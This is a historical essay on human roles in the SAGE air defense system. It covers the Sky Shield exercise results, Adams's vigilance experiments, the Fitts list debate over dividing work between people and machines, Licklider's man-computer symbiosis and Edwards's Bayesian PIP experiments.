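An operator couldn't change the program's rules from a console. The tracking method, guidance equations and available kinds of display were all in the program, which arrived on a master tape. The local geography and the list of radars were on a tape that programmers had to update. The first guidance program took no account of how wide a turn a fighter needed. The computer kept sending corrections, so the fighter would still eventually come round to about the right heading, but in an attack from the side it had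 to reach a particular position before turning in. An Intercept Director might have spotted the problem on his first shift, but fixing it required a new version of the program.

Earnest recalled that new versions of the program typically came many months apart. Programmers at a center could make emergency corrections, but they could not change the master tape and had to submit their corrections to headquarters for the next version. The crews in the RAND experiments had been able to change their procedures after a bad session and try again in the next. SAGE crews could still change how they divided their own work, but they had to persuade someone else to change the program. The SAGE Programming Agency thought that poor communication between users and technicians was probably the greatest single obstacle to using any computer system well. It tried to improve communication by training some former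 weapons controllers as programmers.

### What Sky Shield measured

The largest tests of the defenses were three exercises called Sky Shield, in September 1960, October 1961 and September 1962. American and Canadian authorities grounded civil aviation while friendly bombers acted as the enemy. In the first exercise, 310 bombers faced about 360 interceptors, which flew 1,129 times. The interceptors tried to engage bombers on 730 of those flights, and missile crews simulated another 402 engagements, 52 of them with Bomarcs, for a total of more than three attempts per bomber.

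NORAD kept the results secret until 1997, when the government declassified most of them. Smithsonian magazine reports these findings, without saying which exercise each came from:

- Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection.
- Of the flights that the defenders did detect, 40 percent then escaped tracking by changing their altitude or the size or shape of their formation.
- SAGE tracked less than one third of the total distance that bombers flew within radar coverage.
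- The defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers.

The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, an Air National Guard account, gives about 25 percent for the 1961 exercise. The two figures probably come from the same declassified report, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Most of the losses came before anyone had to choose a weapon. If the 40 percent figure also holds for low-altitude flights, the defenders detected a little over 50 of every 100 and kept track of a little over 30. Even a perfect Weapons Director could have attacked only the flights being tracked. More fighters would not have helped much, because the shortage was in usable tracks.

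Two weaknesses explain most of this. The first was in the concept of the defense. Radar waves travel nearly in straight lines, so a low aircraft stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. No operator or program could fix that without more radars or radars in aircraft. The second was in the equipment and software. Simple chaff degraded SAGE so badly that operators had to take over from the automatic system and track by hand. But the chaff had already ruined the picture they were working from, and the bombers stayed obscured until they were well past the point where they could release their weapons.

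There is much less evidence about human error. The published figures don't distinguish between bombers that never appeared on a screen, bombers that appeared but went unnoticed, and bombers that an operator saw but mislabeled. Some operators surely made mistakes in twelve hours of simulated war. A fair test would have needed a recording of what each screen showed and what the operator did in response. The program recorded its runs on tape, so NORAD may have had this material.

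General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, objected to treating the exercise as a contest. He said that the bombers had presented themselves as targets so that crews could practice, and that safety restrictions and the absence of simulated nuclear damage had distorted many results. He had an obvious interest in discouraging people from scoring the exercise, but his objections are sound. However, they don't suggest that the real defense would have done better. NORAD counted anything below 5,000 feet as low and acknowledged that real attackers would fly lower, where its radars were weakest. Real warheads would also have destroyed some of the direction centers.

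Identifying aircraft was also different from usual during the exercises. Grounding the airliners removed most of the harmless traffic, while some bombers strayed from their assigned routes and forced the defenders to send reserve fighters to identify them. The Department of Defense also announced the first exercise weeks in advance, so Sky Shield tested crews who were awake and expecting an attack.

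The results weren't entirely bad for the defense. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the Strategic Air Command's tactics, and that the bombers afterward switched from high-altitude formations to single flights at low altitude. The defenders must have had some success against the high formations. The switch also makes sense because nearly half of the low-altitude flights had escaped detection.

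### Handling exceptions, or following the screen

In the designers' account, the machine does the routine work and people handle unusual patterns and tactical judgments. This account fits the positions in the center but includes little about how the work was spread over a day. About 600 civilian flights approached the continent daily, an average of one every 2.4 minutes for the whole defense, with far fewer at most individual centers. Nearly all were harmless, and an identification operator spent his peacetime career confirming this. A Weapons Director could spend his peacetime career without ever facing a hostile bomber.

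The speakers at the 1998 talk aren't good witnesses to whether operators were bored, though boredom is easy to infer from those numbers. Earnest and Wong built the system and Edwards studied it as a historian, and none of them described working a night shift at a console. Earnest said that SAGE "worked fine in peacetime," and that generals and congressmen came to admire its dim rooms and glowing blue screens. Edwards claimed that people had fudged many of the tests to make the system look better. He gave no examples, and the Sky Shield results suggest that NORAD was at least willing to record bad news in private.

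There is better evidence that people came to depend on the displays. Cold War Radar's *People under SAGE*, a Canadian online exhibit, says that operations changed little but many became automatic. Canada reduced the number of its fighter control operators in the early 1960s, and some trades disappeared. The remaining people made decisions "based on the computer's assessment." This saved labor but left fewer people with recent practice in building an air picture without a computer. During the 1961 exercise, the officers at McGuire watched letters move across a screen and had no practical way to check most of them except by asking another part of the same system.

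Both accounts can be true. SAGE did give people the exceptions, but those exceptions were rare, and the system used the same radar data to raise the alarm and to show the operator its cause.

### How much could a Weapons Director control?

As long as the radars worked, a Weapons Director's screen showed tracks from the whole sector. It also showed possible interception points and the state of his own weapons, and he could call up radar data. The label "hostile" was assigned in another room. Against low-flying bombers or under heavy chaff, the track he needed might not appear, and his screen would look much as it would if no bombers were there.

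His time depended on where the radar first detected the bomber. Suppose it is 200 nautical miles from its target, flying at 480 knots, and he wants a fighter to meet it at least 50 miles out. The bomber reaches that point in just under 19 minutes. A fighter based near the target and flying at 600 knots covers the 50 miles in five minutes, and might need five more to get airborne. If identification has also taken five minutes, he has less than four left to decide. These delays are assumptions, but they show how small the margin was. The B-52s that came in from the Atlantic in the 1961 exercise descended to 1,000 feet, where a radar at sea level would detect them only about 40 miles away. Unless a radar ship or aircraft had detected them farther out, that would leave about five minutes for the entire sequence.

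He could judge the computer's weapons advice fairly well, because he knew what his fighters could do and could see when a proposed interception made no sense. The identification was harder to judge. He could telephone the people responsible for it, and if he chose a fighter, the pilot might be able to look at the aircraft. If he chose a Bomarc missile, he was relying on the identification being right. Jamming would have made identification less reliable when he had the least time to question it.

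His strongest point was his authority. He could decline to attack a track, choose a weapon within the limits set by his superiors, and hand the target to an Intercept Director, and the computer could not complete the launch on its own. He was effectively in the loop against a high-flying bomber in clear radar conditions, at least when he sent a fighter. If the attack came in low or was hidden by chaff, he would often have had no track on which to use that authority.

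## The Illinois vigilance experiments: does attention fail at a computer display?

A Weapons Director could attack only a track that somebody had noticed. During the Second World War, trained radar operators had missed targets that were visible on their screens, and missed more of them as a watch went on. Psychologists call sustained attention to a display with rare signals "vigilance", and its decline over a watch the "vigilance decrement". Jack Adams, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, tested for the Air Force whether this decrement also occurred at computer displays. Over sessions of two and a half or three hours, his subjects responded slightly more slowly but missed almost no signals, and he concluded that the decrement was too small to matter in most systems. His measurements look sound, but his subjects had far more signals to respond to than an operator waiting for a real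 attack would.

### Wartime radar and Mackworth's clock

British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay used radar to hunt for German submarines, and an operator might watch his scope through a long flight for a single blip. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on keeping tank crews alert, these men were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as time passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

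Mackworth reduced the job to a very simple task. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1 percent of the pointer's 1,200 movements. Grier et al. (2003) say that signals typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events in laboratory tasks and may be rarer in real jobs.

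In Mackworth's experiments, people became worse at detecting signals within half an hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the drop at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth also told some people to expect a telephone message during the task. They did worse overall while waiting, but improved sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Telling people that an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, made no difference. Knowing how important their work was may therefore not have been enough to keep air defense crews alert.

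In the United States, Donald Lindsley and his colleagues got a similar result with simulated A-scopes, radar displays that show an echo as a bump on a line. In his chapter of the wartime summary report of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), Lindsley recommended search-radar watches of less than an hour. Operators who had to work four hours or more were to rest for at least a day before doing so again. Lindsley had only limited experiments to go on, and he warned against applying the results to other kinds of radar work.

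*The Watching*, a MITRE review of vigilance research, reports that the wartime decrement was greatest when the signal was brief, faint, simple or improbable. A symbol on a SAGE console was neither brief nor faint, and the display around it was much more complicated than a clock face. But an attack was less probable than any laboratory signal. The wartime findings could therefore support either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast of how well operators would stay attentive at the new consoles.

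### A simulated air defense watch

Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, his final report to the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, pointed out that nearly all vigilance research still used tasks modeled on wartime radar. In those tasks, a person watched one source of weak signals that soon disappeared. An operator in a semi-automatic system watched many sources at once, and a signal was often a letter or number that stayed on the screen until he dealt with it. The few earlier experiments with several sources had found no decline in performance over time, so Adams wasn't sure he would find one.

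The Army had the same worry. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance*, an Army research plan from 1961, found 75 job positions that seemed to involve vigilance, 62 of them visual, although its staff expected closer study to reduce the number drastically. The Army's air defense research unit at Fort Bliss ran 14 experiments on the conditions that affect monitoring. Bergum and Lehr (1963) reported these experiments in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, two months after Adams's report.

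For most of his experiments, Adams used a film of moving aircraft symbols, projected from behind onto a round glass screen 22 inches across. The screen represented an area 1,000 miles wide, so the symbols moved slowly and the picture looked almost still. Each symbol had a three-digit number and the letter G. The signal was a change from G to F, which lasted 20 seconds. Each observer sat alone in a soundproofed room for three hours and pressed buttons when he saw a change.

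Someone who has 20 seconds to notice a clear letter will usually notice it, so counting misses would have revealed little. Adams instead measured the delay between the change and the first button press.

### Slower, except when there was a decision to make

In the earliest experiment, six symbols were always on the screen. Twelve people had only to report the change, by pressing a button marked F and the three digits of the symbol's number. Another twelve also had to make a four-way decision about whether the symbol was above or below the center line and whether its number was odd or even. Everyone did one watch with a signal every minute on average (180 signals) and another with a signal every five minutes on average (36 signals).

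Detection was at least 96 percent in every condition. At the faster signal rate, 96 percent would mean missing about seven signals in three hours. The people who only reported changes became slower as the watch went on, but those who made the four-way decision did not. The signal rate made no reliable difference to either group.

Adams also found that people were slower to notice a change in a symbol when it was far from the others, and that this delay grew during the watch. They seemed to keep looking where most of the symbols were. This could matter in air defense, where a single bomber might approach far from the airline routes.

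The next experiment compared 6 symbols with 36, again with and without the four-way decision. It used four groups of 15 people and a signal every five minutes. People responded more slowly to the crowded screen from the start, but their performance did not decline faster. As before, only the groups without a decision slowed significantly during the watch. Another psychologist, R. A. Monty, confirmed the effect of the decision in 1962.

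Adams's claim that a decision "eliminated" the decrement is a little strong. In the 36-symbol experiment, he tested each group's trend separately, and a trend that isn't statistically significant in 15 people may still exist. To settle the matter, he would have had to compare the trends with each other, as he did in the earlier experiment, where the comparison favored the decision group.

The timing may also have hidden a decline in the decision groups' attention. If they pressed a decision button first, their recorded delay included the time they took to decide. They could then have become slower at noticing changes but quicker at working out odd and even, with no net change in the delay. Adams doesn't say enough about the order in which they pressed the buttons to rule this out.

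### The arousal hypothesis

Adams thought the best available explanation for vigilance was the arousal hypothesis, which came from research on the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem. The signal from a sight or sound travels along a specific pathway to the part of the brain's outer layer that handles it. It also travels through the reticular formation, which excites the outer layer broadly and makes the animal alert. Without this general excitation, an animal may receive the signal and still not respond. In experiments, cats became less alert when the same stimulus was repeated and alert again when it changed.

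On this account, attention fades during a watch because nothing on the screen changes enough to keep the brain aroused. More stimulation, or more varied stimulation, should therefore prevent the decrement. Thought and movement can also excite the reticular formation, so the stimulation need not come from the screen. Adams and his colleagues tried six ways of adding stimulation.

| Added stimulation | What they compared | Did it prevent slowing? |
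|---|---|---|
| More signals | One a minute with one every five minutes | No |
| More symbols | 36 with 6 | No |
| Making a decision | A four-way choice with a simple report | Yes, in two experiments |
| Using memory | Recalling the last number at each of four displays with a simple report | No |
| Larger eye and head movements | Four displays spread over 18, 36, 72 or 144 degrees | No |
| A change in eye and head movements | Scanning in a regular order, a random order, or a switch between them | No |

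For the last three tests, Adams replaced the film with small number displays on a curved track in front of the person. In the memory task, when a new number appeared, the person had to report the number that had last appeared in that place, so he always had to remember four numbers. This mental effort was not enough to keep people alert. They slowed down over two and a half hours about as much as those who simply pressed a button.

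Adams described the results as mixed and said there were no grounds yet for rejecting the hypothesis. He suggested that six symbols might already provide enough stimulation, so that 36 could add nothing. This is a weak defense, because people watching six symbols did slow down when they had no decision to make. He also suggested that variety might matter more than amount, but changing the pattern of eye movements had no effect either. He was right that the hypothesis was too vague to test properly, since it didn't specify which stimulation counted. For a designer, the useful result was the narrower finding that people did not slow down when they had to make a simple choice about each signal.

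The group also examined uncertainty about when and where a signal would appear. C. H. Baker had earlier found a decrement when the gaps between signals varied widely but not when they varied less. Adams and Lawrence Boulter gave one group of 20 people a signal exactly every 220 seconds. The gaps varied moderately for a second group and from 15 seconds to 15 minutes for a third. All three groups slowed down by about the same amount. In another experiment, with three displays spread over 144 degrees, uncertainty about the place made people distinctly slower than uncertainty about the time, presumably because they were often looking at the wrong display. Adams recommended putting displays close together, or combining them into one, so that operators would have less searching to do.

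### Ten watches, and a way to train people

A three-hour experiment can't show how people perform when they do the same job every day, so Adams had 12 people watch six symbols for three hours on nine consecutive days, and once more after a week off. They slowed down within each watch, but they were no slower on the ninth day than on the first, and the week off made no difference.

He repeated the schedule with 12 people and a crowded screen, which had 33 symbols according to his results and 36 according to the journal article's abstract. In that article, *Monitoring of Complex Visual Display*, Adams, Humes and Sieveking (1963) reported that people improved from day to day, which suggests that they were learning how to search the screen. Adams and colleagues were optimistic about "man's tolerance of boredom." Ten sessions may be enough to show that boredom doesn't quickly ruin performance,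 but a military posting lasts much longer, and the participants knew when the experiment would end.

The crowded screen roughly tripled the average time people took to detect a change. The number of symbols mattered much more than the three hours spent on watch.

The training experiment, the most practical part of the program, had three groups of 15 people do four daily watches. During the first two watches, the experimenter told people in one group after every response how their time compared with their own best average. A second group heard only the number of the symbol that had changed, and a third heard nothing. Nobody got feedback in the last two watches. The group that had been told about its times was faster during training and stayed faster afterward. Hearing a voice after each response didn't help the second group, so the benefit came from the information about response times.

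This agrees with RAND's experience that crews improve when someone tells them how they did, and Adams had comparison groups, which RAND lacked. But he acknowledged that he had evidence for only two watches after the training ended. The method also needs practice signals, which the System Training Program could supply.

### How far a bomber flies in a second

Adams concluded that the vigilance decrement was "no serious threat to most man-machine systems." The average delay never grew by more than two seconds over a watch, and it almost always grew by less than one. He limited this conclusion to complex displays with letters and numbers that stay visible for several seconds, and to watches of up to three hours.

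A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers 880 feet in one second. The operator's extra delay was shorter than the two and a half seconds he waited for SAGE to redraw his screen. In the earlier example of a high-flying bomber, it would have used about half a percent of the Weapons Director's decision time. If the averages describe what individual operators did, Adams was right to call the loss trivial.

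But an average can hide a serious lapse. Suppose a person normally responds in two seconds. Late in the watch, he still does so 19 times out of 20, but once his attention wanders and he takes 20 seconds. His average rises by only 0.9 seconds, which Adams would have counted as a trivial decrement. In the extra 18 seconds of that one lapse, the bomber flies about three miles.

Later experiments suggest that this pattern is real. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) describes a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study of how air traffic controllers might cope with highly automated radar. For two hours, 48 male students watched a simulated display of 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. They looked for the number 999 in an aircraft's altitude, which they understood to mean a malfunction that the computer had missed. There were 40 such signals,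 each lasting up to a minute.

The students missed only one of 1,920 signals. They took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond with 4 aircraft and 3.7 seconds with 8, and neither group slowed down reliably during the session. With 16 aircraft the average was 7.6 seconds, and it increased during the session. The fastest responses stayed about the same, and the increase came mostly from the slowest, which averaged 17 seconds in the first half hour and 23 seconds in the last.

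Thackray and colleagues thought these long delays were lapses of attention. Some students closed their eyes briefly, more often later in the session, but the closures averaged 2.4 seconds and couldn't account for delays of 20 seconds. Heart rate and other physical measures didn't distinguish the students with 16 aircraft from the rest, and afterward the students described themselves as only slightly bored and reasonably attentive. If that is typical, a supervisor could not have found out by asking who was having lapses.

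Thackray and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein that had produced larger effects. People watched for symbols that appeared or disappeared on a grid. With 32 symbols and 36 signals an hour, the average response time rose from 8 seconds to 22 over 100 minutes, and the long delays from 24 to 46. A bomber at 600 miles an hour covers more than seven and a half miles in 46 seconds. That delay would also use up about 15 percent of the five minutes defenders might have against a low-flying B-52.

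These results are hard to reconcile with Adams's. He had used 36 symbols and only 12 signals an hour, conditions that should have made performance worse, yet Thackray and colleagues estimated that his participants slowed by only about a second. They could not explain the difference. Adams's signals disappeared after 20 seconds, which cut off the longest delays, but he reported that people detected nearly all of them, so the cutoff can't explain much. Howell's task also required some short-term memory, which may have made it harder. At present, the safest reading is that people watch up to about eight symbols well, at least for a few hours, and that crowded displays sometimes produce dangerous lapses for reasons nobody has identified.

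### Watching for something that almost never happens

Adams found no difference between one signal a minute and one every five minutes, the slowest schedule in his main experiments. But even the slowest schedule gave a person 36 chances in three hours to practice and to confirm that his attention was worthwhile. The finding therefore can't be applied to an air defense operator who might wait years for a hostile bomber.

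Several findings suggest that the wait between signals matters. When Howell's group raised the rate from 36 signals an hour to 90, the large decrement disappeared. Jerison and Pickett theorized that people keep looking when looking is rewarded, and become inattentive when they look many times and find nothing. The Army plan cites an experiment in which people made far fewer observations after the experimenter penalized them for looking when there was no signal. Adams's results with 36 symbols don't fit the theory, as Thackray and colleagues noted, so it is at best incomplete.

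A low signal rate can also affect detection after the rate rises. The Army plan reported that people who had trained with few signals detected fewer at first when the rate went up, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several later studies with a similar result. Operators at a quiet station that suddenly came under attack would be in much the same position. Adams's participants in the 36-symbol experiment, however, practiced the day before with a signal every minute, which could have made them more attentive than operators who had come to expect no signals.

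Part of the effect may be a change in willingness to report. Someone unsure whether he saw a signal has to weigh the chance of missing one against the chance of a false alarm. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell a signal from its background. It measures that ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of signals he reports, F is the proportion of non-signals he wrongly reports as signals, and z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

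For example, a person might start by reporting 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of non-signals. The two z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. An hour later he reports 69 percent of signals and 7 percent of non-signals. The values are now about 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still 2. He can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but he has become more cautious about reporting them. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, many experiments have found this kind of change, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals really are. The ability itself seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks.

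Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that it may have several causes other than a loss of sensitivity. Fraulini et al. (2017) responded by defending the traditional view that a watch uses up mental resources faster than the person can replace them. Shorter watches make sense if operators are running out of attention, but if they have become reluctant to report signals, it may help more for commanders to give them realistic practice signals and avoid punishing false alarms.

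The effect of complexity is also unsettled. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment in which watching three displays made the decrement much worse, as well as later work supporting Adams's view that a more demanding task can reduce it. Other researchers found that this benefit disappears once the demands exceed a fairly low level. The chapter also describes performance in Adams's complex tasks as "far from perfect" in the number of signals missed. This conflicts with his own final report, which gives detection rates of 96 percent or more, though the chapter cites a later study by his group that may have had different results.

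Detecting signals was only part of an operator's job. Adams's participants had to notice an F and, at most, decide whether a number was odd. They could see the right answer on the screen, and a mistake had no consequences for them. An identification officer, by contrast, often had too little information to be sure what an aircraft was. Adams argued that operators of real systems would probably show no decrement because their work often included decisions. His experiments make it plausible that such operators would keep responding promptly, but provide no evidence about whether they would judge an ambiguous track correctly, or act on that judgment if the computer had labeled the track differently.

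A designer can have the computer do some of the watching by sounding an alarm, as SAGE did when a hostile track reached the weapons room. But the person then has to watch for failures that don't set off the alarm. *Vigilance and Target Detection* makes the same point about automated systems in general, where the problem of keeping watch returns when equipment malfunctions or something unusual happens. Lisanne Bainbridge later made this difficulty central to her criticism of automation. Psychologists would call one form of it automation bias, in which people treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Adams's participants had no alarm, so they had to keep searching the screen.

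## Computer advice to commanders: the 1960s debate and experiments on who should decide

Adams's subjects only had to notice that a letter had changed, but once a crew has noticed a change, its commander still has to work out what the tracks and reports mean and choose what to do. During the 1960s, psychologists and engineers argued about how much of this a computer should do. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposed the most ambitious scheme, in which people would judge each report separately and a computer would combine these judgments into an overall conclusion. In his main experiment, this produced much stronger conclusions than people reached by themselves, though nobody could check whether those conclusions were right. The scheme seemed to work best when the people making the judgments couldn't see the computer's conclusions.

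### The Fitts list

The debate over how to divide tasks between people and machines began in civil aviation. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) is a research plan by ten psychologists, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. They compared people with the machines of the day and listed six things that people seemed to do better and five that machines seemed to do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list, which follows in slightly shortened form.

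| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
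| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A designer who follows the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and leaves the rest to people. In a command center, the computer would calculate interceptions and keep records while officers recognized odd patterns and exercised judgment. SAGE's designers divided the work roughly this way.

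Fitts's group was more cautious than many of its later readers. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and it listed cost, training and keeping up skills as other considerations. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected some readers to dispute the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines," and he believed that experiments could settle the question. Adams's results supported those who disputed this view, at least for displays with frequent signals.

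Critics have since complained that the list leaves out fatigue, motivation, learning and the organization around the operator. The most damaging objection for command work is that people's strengths change once a designer acts on the list. De Winter and Dodou quote Sidney Dekker, who argued that using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in people rather than simply replacing a human weakness. If the computer does all the tracking, the officer who is supposed to exercise judgment has fewer chances to learn how tracks go wrong.

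De Winter and Dodou think the critics expect too much. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains how people have already divided work with machines, and they judge it by criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and how widely it applies. In their view, it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that a task is worth automating if a machine does it better. More detailed methods tend to cover fewer cases. One, for example, calculates a driver's mental workload from age, speed and the curve of the road to decide how long a car should wait between messages.

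This is a fair defense of the list as a description, although it may be too easy, because almost any history of engineering would fit the rule that people automate what machines do better. Defending the list this way also means giving up what engineers most wanted from it, which was guidance on systems that nobody had built yet. The list also doesn't settle who has authority, since an officer can have excellent judgment but no right to overrule the machine.

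### Jordan's objection to the comparison

In the early 1960s, two practitioners, Swain and Wohl, wrote that engineers still had no adequate method for dividing functions between people and machines, and that ten years of work had not improved on Fitts. Nehemiah Jordan took up their complaint in a 1963 paper and blamed the practice of comparing people with machines. He argued that the two were complementary, so designers should ask how to combine them instead of which was better at a task. He conceded, in a passage De Winter and Dodou quote, that the facts in all the existing versions of Fitts's list "are all correct."

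It is hard to compare a person with a computer fairly in a job like the SAGE Weapons Director's. To test which of them chooses interceptors better, an experimenter has to define "better," perhaps as the number of correct choices per minute. A definition that precise gives a programmer most of what he needs to automate the choice. The comparison also ignores anything the definition omits, such as the director's suspicion that the target is really an airliner. The director then appears merely slower than the computer, because the experiment tests him only on the kind of work a computer does.

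Jordan's alternative is hard to use, however. A programmer still has to know whether the program or an officer labels a track hostile, and calling people and machines "complementary" doesn't settle that. Dekker and David Woods later accepted this consequence and recommended that developers stop asking "who does what" and instead make automation a good team player. That could well improve a display or a procedure, but in a weapons system someone has to know before the raid who decides whether to release the missile.

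### Licklider's partnership

In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, proposed a much closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, with people and computers thinking through a problem together while it was still changing. He had a low opinion of systems described as semi-automatic. He thought they had started out as fully automatic systems and fallen short, and that their operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. This explanation is less flattering than that of the SAGE designers, who said they needed people for tactical judgment, but both could be true.

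Licklider illustrated the need for a partnership between people and computers with the example of a battle. A commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an answer and prints twenty feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic that still needs to be simulated. By then the battle would be long over. The computer's speed doesn't help because all the delay comes from the people who have to prepare the problem for it.

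In the partnership, people would set the goals, propose explanations and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which Licklider considered one of an operator's most important functions because their combined probability is too high to neglect. The computer would do the routine work between decisions. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern matching, but with "a clearly secondary status." In theory, this division leaves the person with real authority.

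He had little evidence. In 1957 he had kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating or plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. The computers of 1960 were also too expensive to reserve for interactive work with one person, although engineers were already working on ways to share them.

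A more serious difficulty arises when the man and the computer disagree. In Licklider's example of a joint decision, the computer suggests a course of action that agrees with the man's intuition, and Licklider notes that SAGE already suggested courses of action. The example does not cover the harder case, in which the suggestion looks wrong to an officer who has four minutes to find out why. A conversation with the computer might help him, but it would also use up that time.

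Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of the tasks people then considered their own. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He took this to leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

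### Judging one report at a time

Edwards's scheme was much more specific, and he tested it. He began with findings that people are poor at combining evidence. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), his final report to the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, describes an experiment he and Lawrence Phillips did with bags of 1,000 poker chips. In one version, each bag was either 60 percent blue or 60 percent red. The experimenters picked a bag at random and drew chips from it, putting each one back, while people estimated the chance that the bag was mostly blue. Even when one color led by 25 chips, which makes the chance that the bag was mostly that color more than 99.99 percent, people estimated it at about 80 to 90 percent.

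Edwards called this conservatism. People changed their minds in the right direction, but not far enough. Rewards for accuracy helped a little without curing it. If people can still read a single piece of evidence reasonably well, the obvious remedy is to have a computer do the adding up. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, give the scheme in its published form, under the abbreviation PIP. For each report, a person estimates a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable that report would be if one hypothesis were true than if another were. The computer then combines the ratios by Bayes's rule, which for two hypotheses is a single multiplication:

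new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose a commander initially puts the odds of an enemy attack at 1 to 99. Three reports then arrive, and an analyst judges them to be 5, 4 and 3 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not.

| | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | | 1 to 99 | 1 percent |
| After the first | 5 | 5 to 99 | 5 percent |
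| After the second | 4 | 20 to 99 | 17 percent |
| After the third | 3 | 60 to 99 | 38 percent |

None of these reports is very alarming alone, but together they multiply the odds by 60. Someone as conservative as the poker-chip subjects would probably put the probability well below 38 percent.

The multiplication is correct only if the reports are independent evidence. If the first report comes in again through another office and the analyst gives it another 5, the odds rise to 300 to 99, a probability of 75 percent, although nobody has learned anything new. Edwards knew about this problem and relied mostly on human judgment to catch it. He also thought designers could often ignore it, especially with data from technical sensors such as missile-warning radars. That seems optimistic, because two readings from one faulty radar can contain the same error.

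### First tests at the System Development Corporation

Kaplan and Newman (1963) first tested the scheme on an easy problem in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*. They asked 18 students to imagine they were commanders receiving reports of nuclear explosions. The enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets and often missed. Each student worked through six booklets of 40 explosions. In half the booklets, the students estimated the probability of each enemy strategy directly. In the others, they assumed each strategy in turn and estimated how probable the reported explosion would be, and the experimenters applied Bayes's rule to their answers.

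The calculated probabilities rose higher and leveled off sooner than the students' direct estimates. Making the bombs less accurate hurt the direct estimates but not the calculated ones. Both methods always gave the correct strategy the highest probability, so the calculation increased confidence in the conclusion without changing it.

A second study from the same company used a more complicated bombing problem, and this time, by Edwards's account, the Bayesian method did slightly worse than direct estimates. The students had apparently simplified the problem, so their judgments no longer fitted the one the experimenters had in mind. A real analyst might also simplify a problem without anyone noticing.

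### The Michigan experiment

Edwards set his main experiment in an imaginary 1975, in the basement of the Pentagon, where an operator had to advise the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether one of several wars was about to start. The operator received reports from missile-warning radars, spies and reconnaissance satellites. Edwards's team wrote 777 reports and a 50-page history of the world from 1964. They trained students in this material for about ten hours, gave them a difficult two-hour exam, and kept the 36 with the best scores.

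The experimenters originally planned to have people estimate the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but six of them tried it and couldn't. One report described a cake at a diplomatic reception. A cake with candied flowers is more probable than one with candied edelweiss, whether or not a war is coming, so this irrelevant detail determined their estimates. The team switched to likelihood ratios, where the detail cancels out because it has the same effect under every hypothesis.

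Each student worked alone through 18 scenarios of 60 reports. After every report, he compared each of five war hypotheses with peace. The students used four methods:

- The PIP group estimated likelihood ratios, and a computer combined them. Ten students started in this group and two dropped out.
- Ten students kept a running estimate of the odds and revised it after each report.
- Ten named a fair price for insurance that would pay 100 if a given war broke out. Edwards meant this to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the data and decides.
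- Six estimated the probability of each war.

The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, and PIP's final odds had a correlation of at least 0.85 with each other group's. But PIP's odds moved much further. When the reports changed PIP's odds tenfold, they changed the running-odds group's by a factor of about 2.6 and the insurance group's by about 1.9. Edwards calculated that when PIP reached odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a war, the running-odds group would be at 4 to 1, the probability group at 4.6 to 1 and the insurance group at 1.9 to 1. He was extrapolating, since his graphs stop at about 10 to 1 in favor of war.

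He was also inconsistent about the size of the advantage. In different places in the report, he describes PIP as four times as efficient as the insurance group, five times, and close to 400 percent more efficient. His own fitted line gives about 3.7 times.

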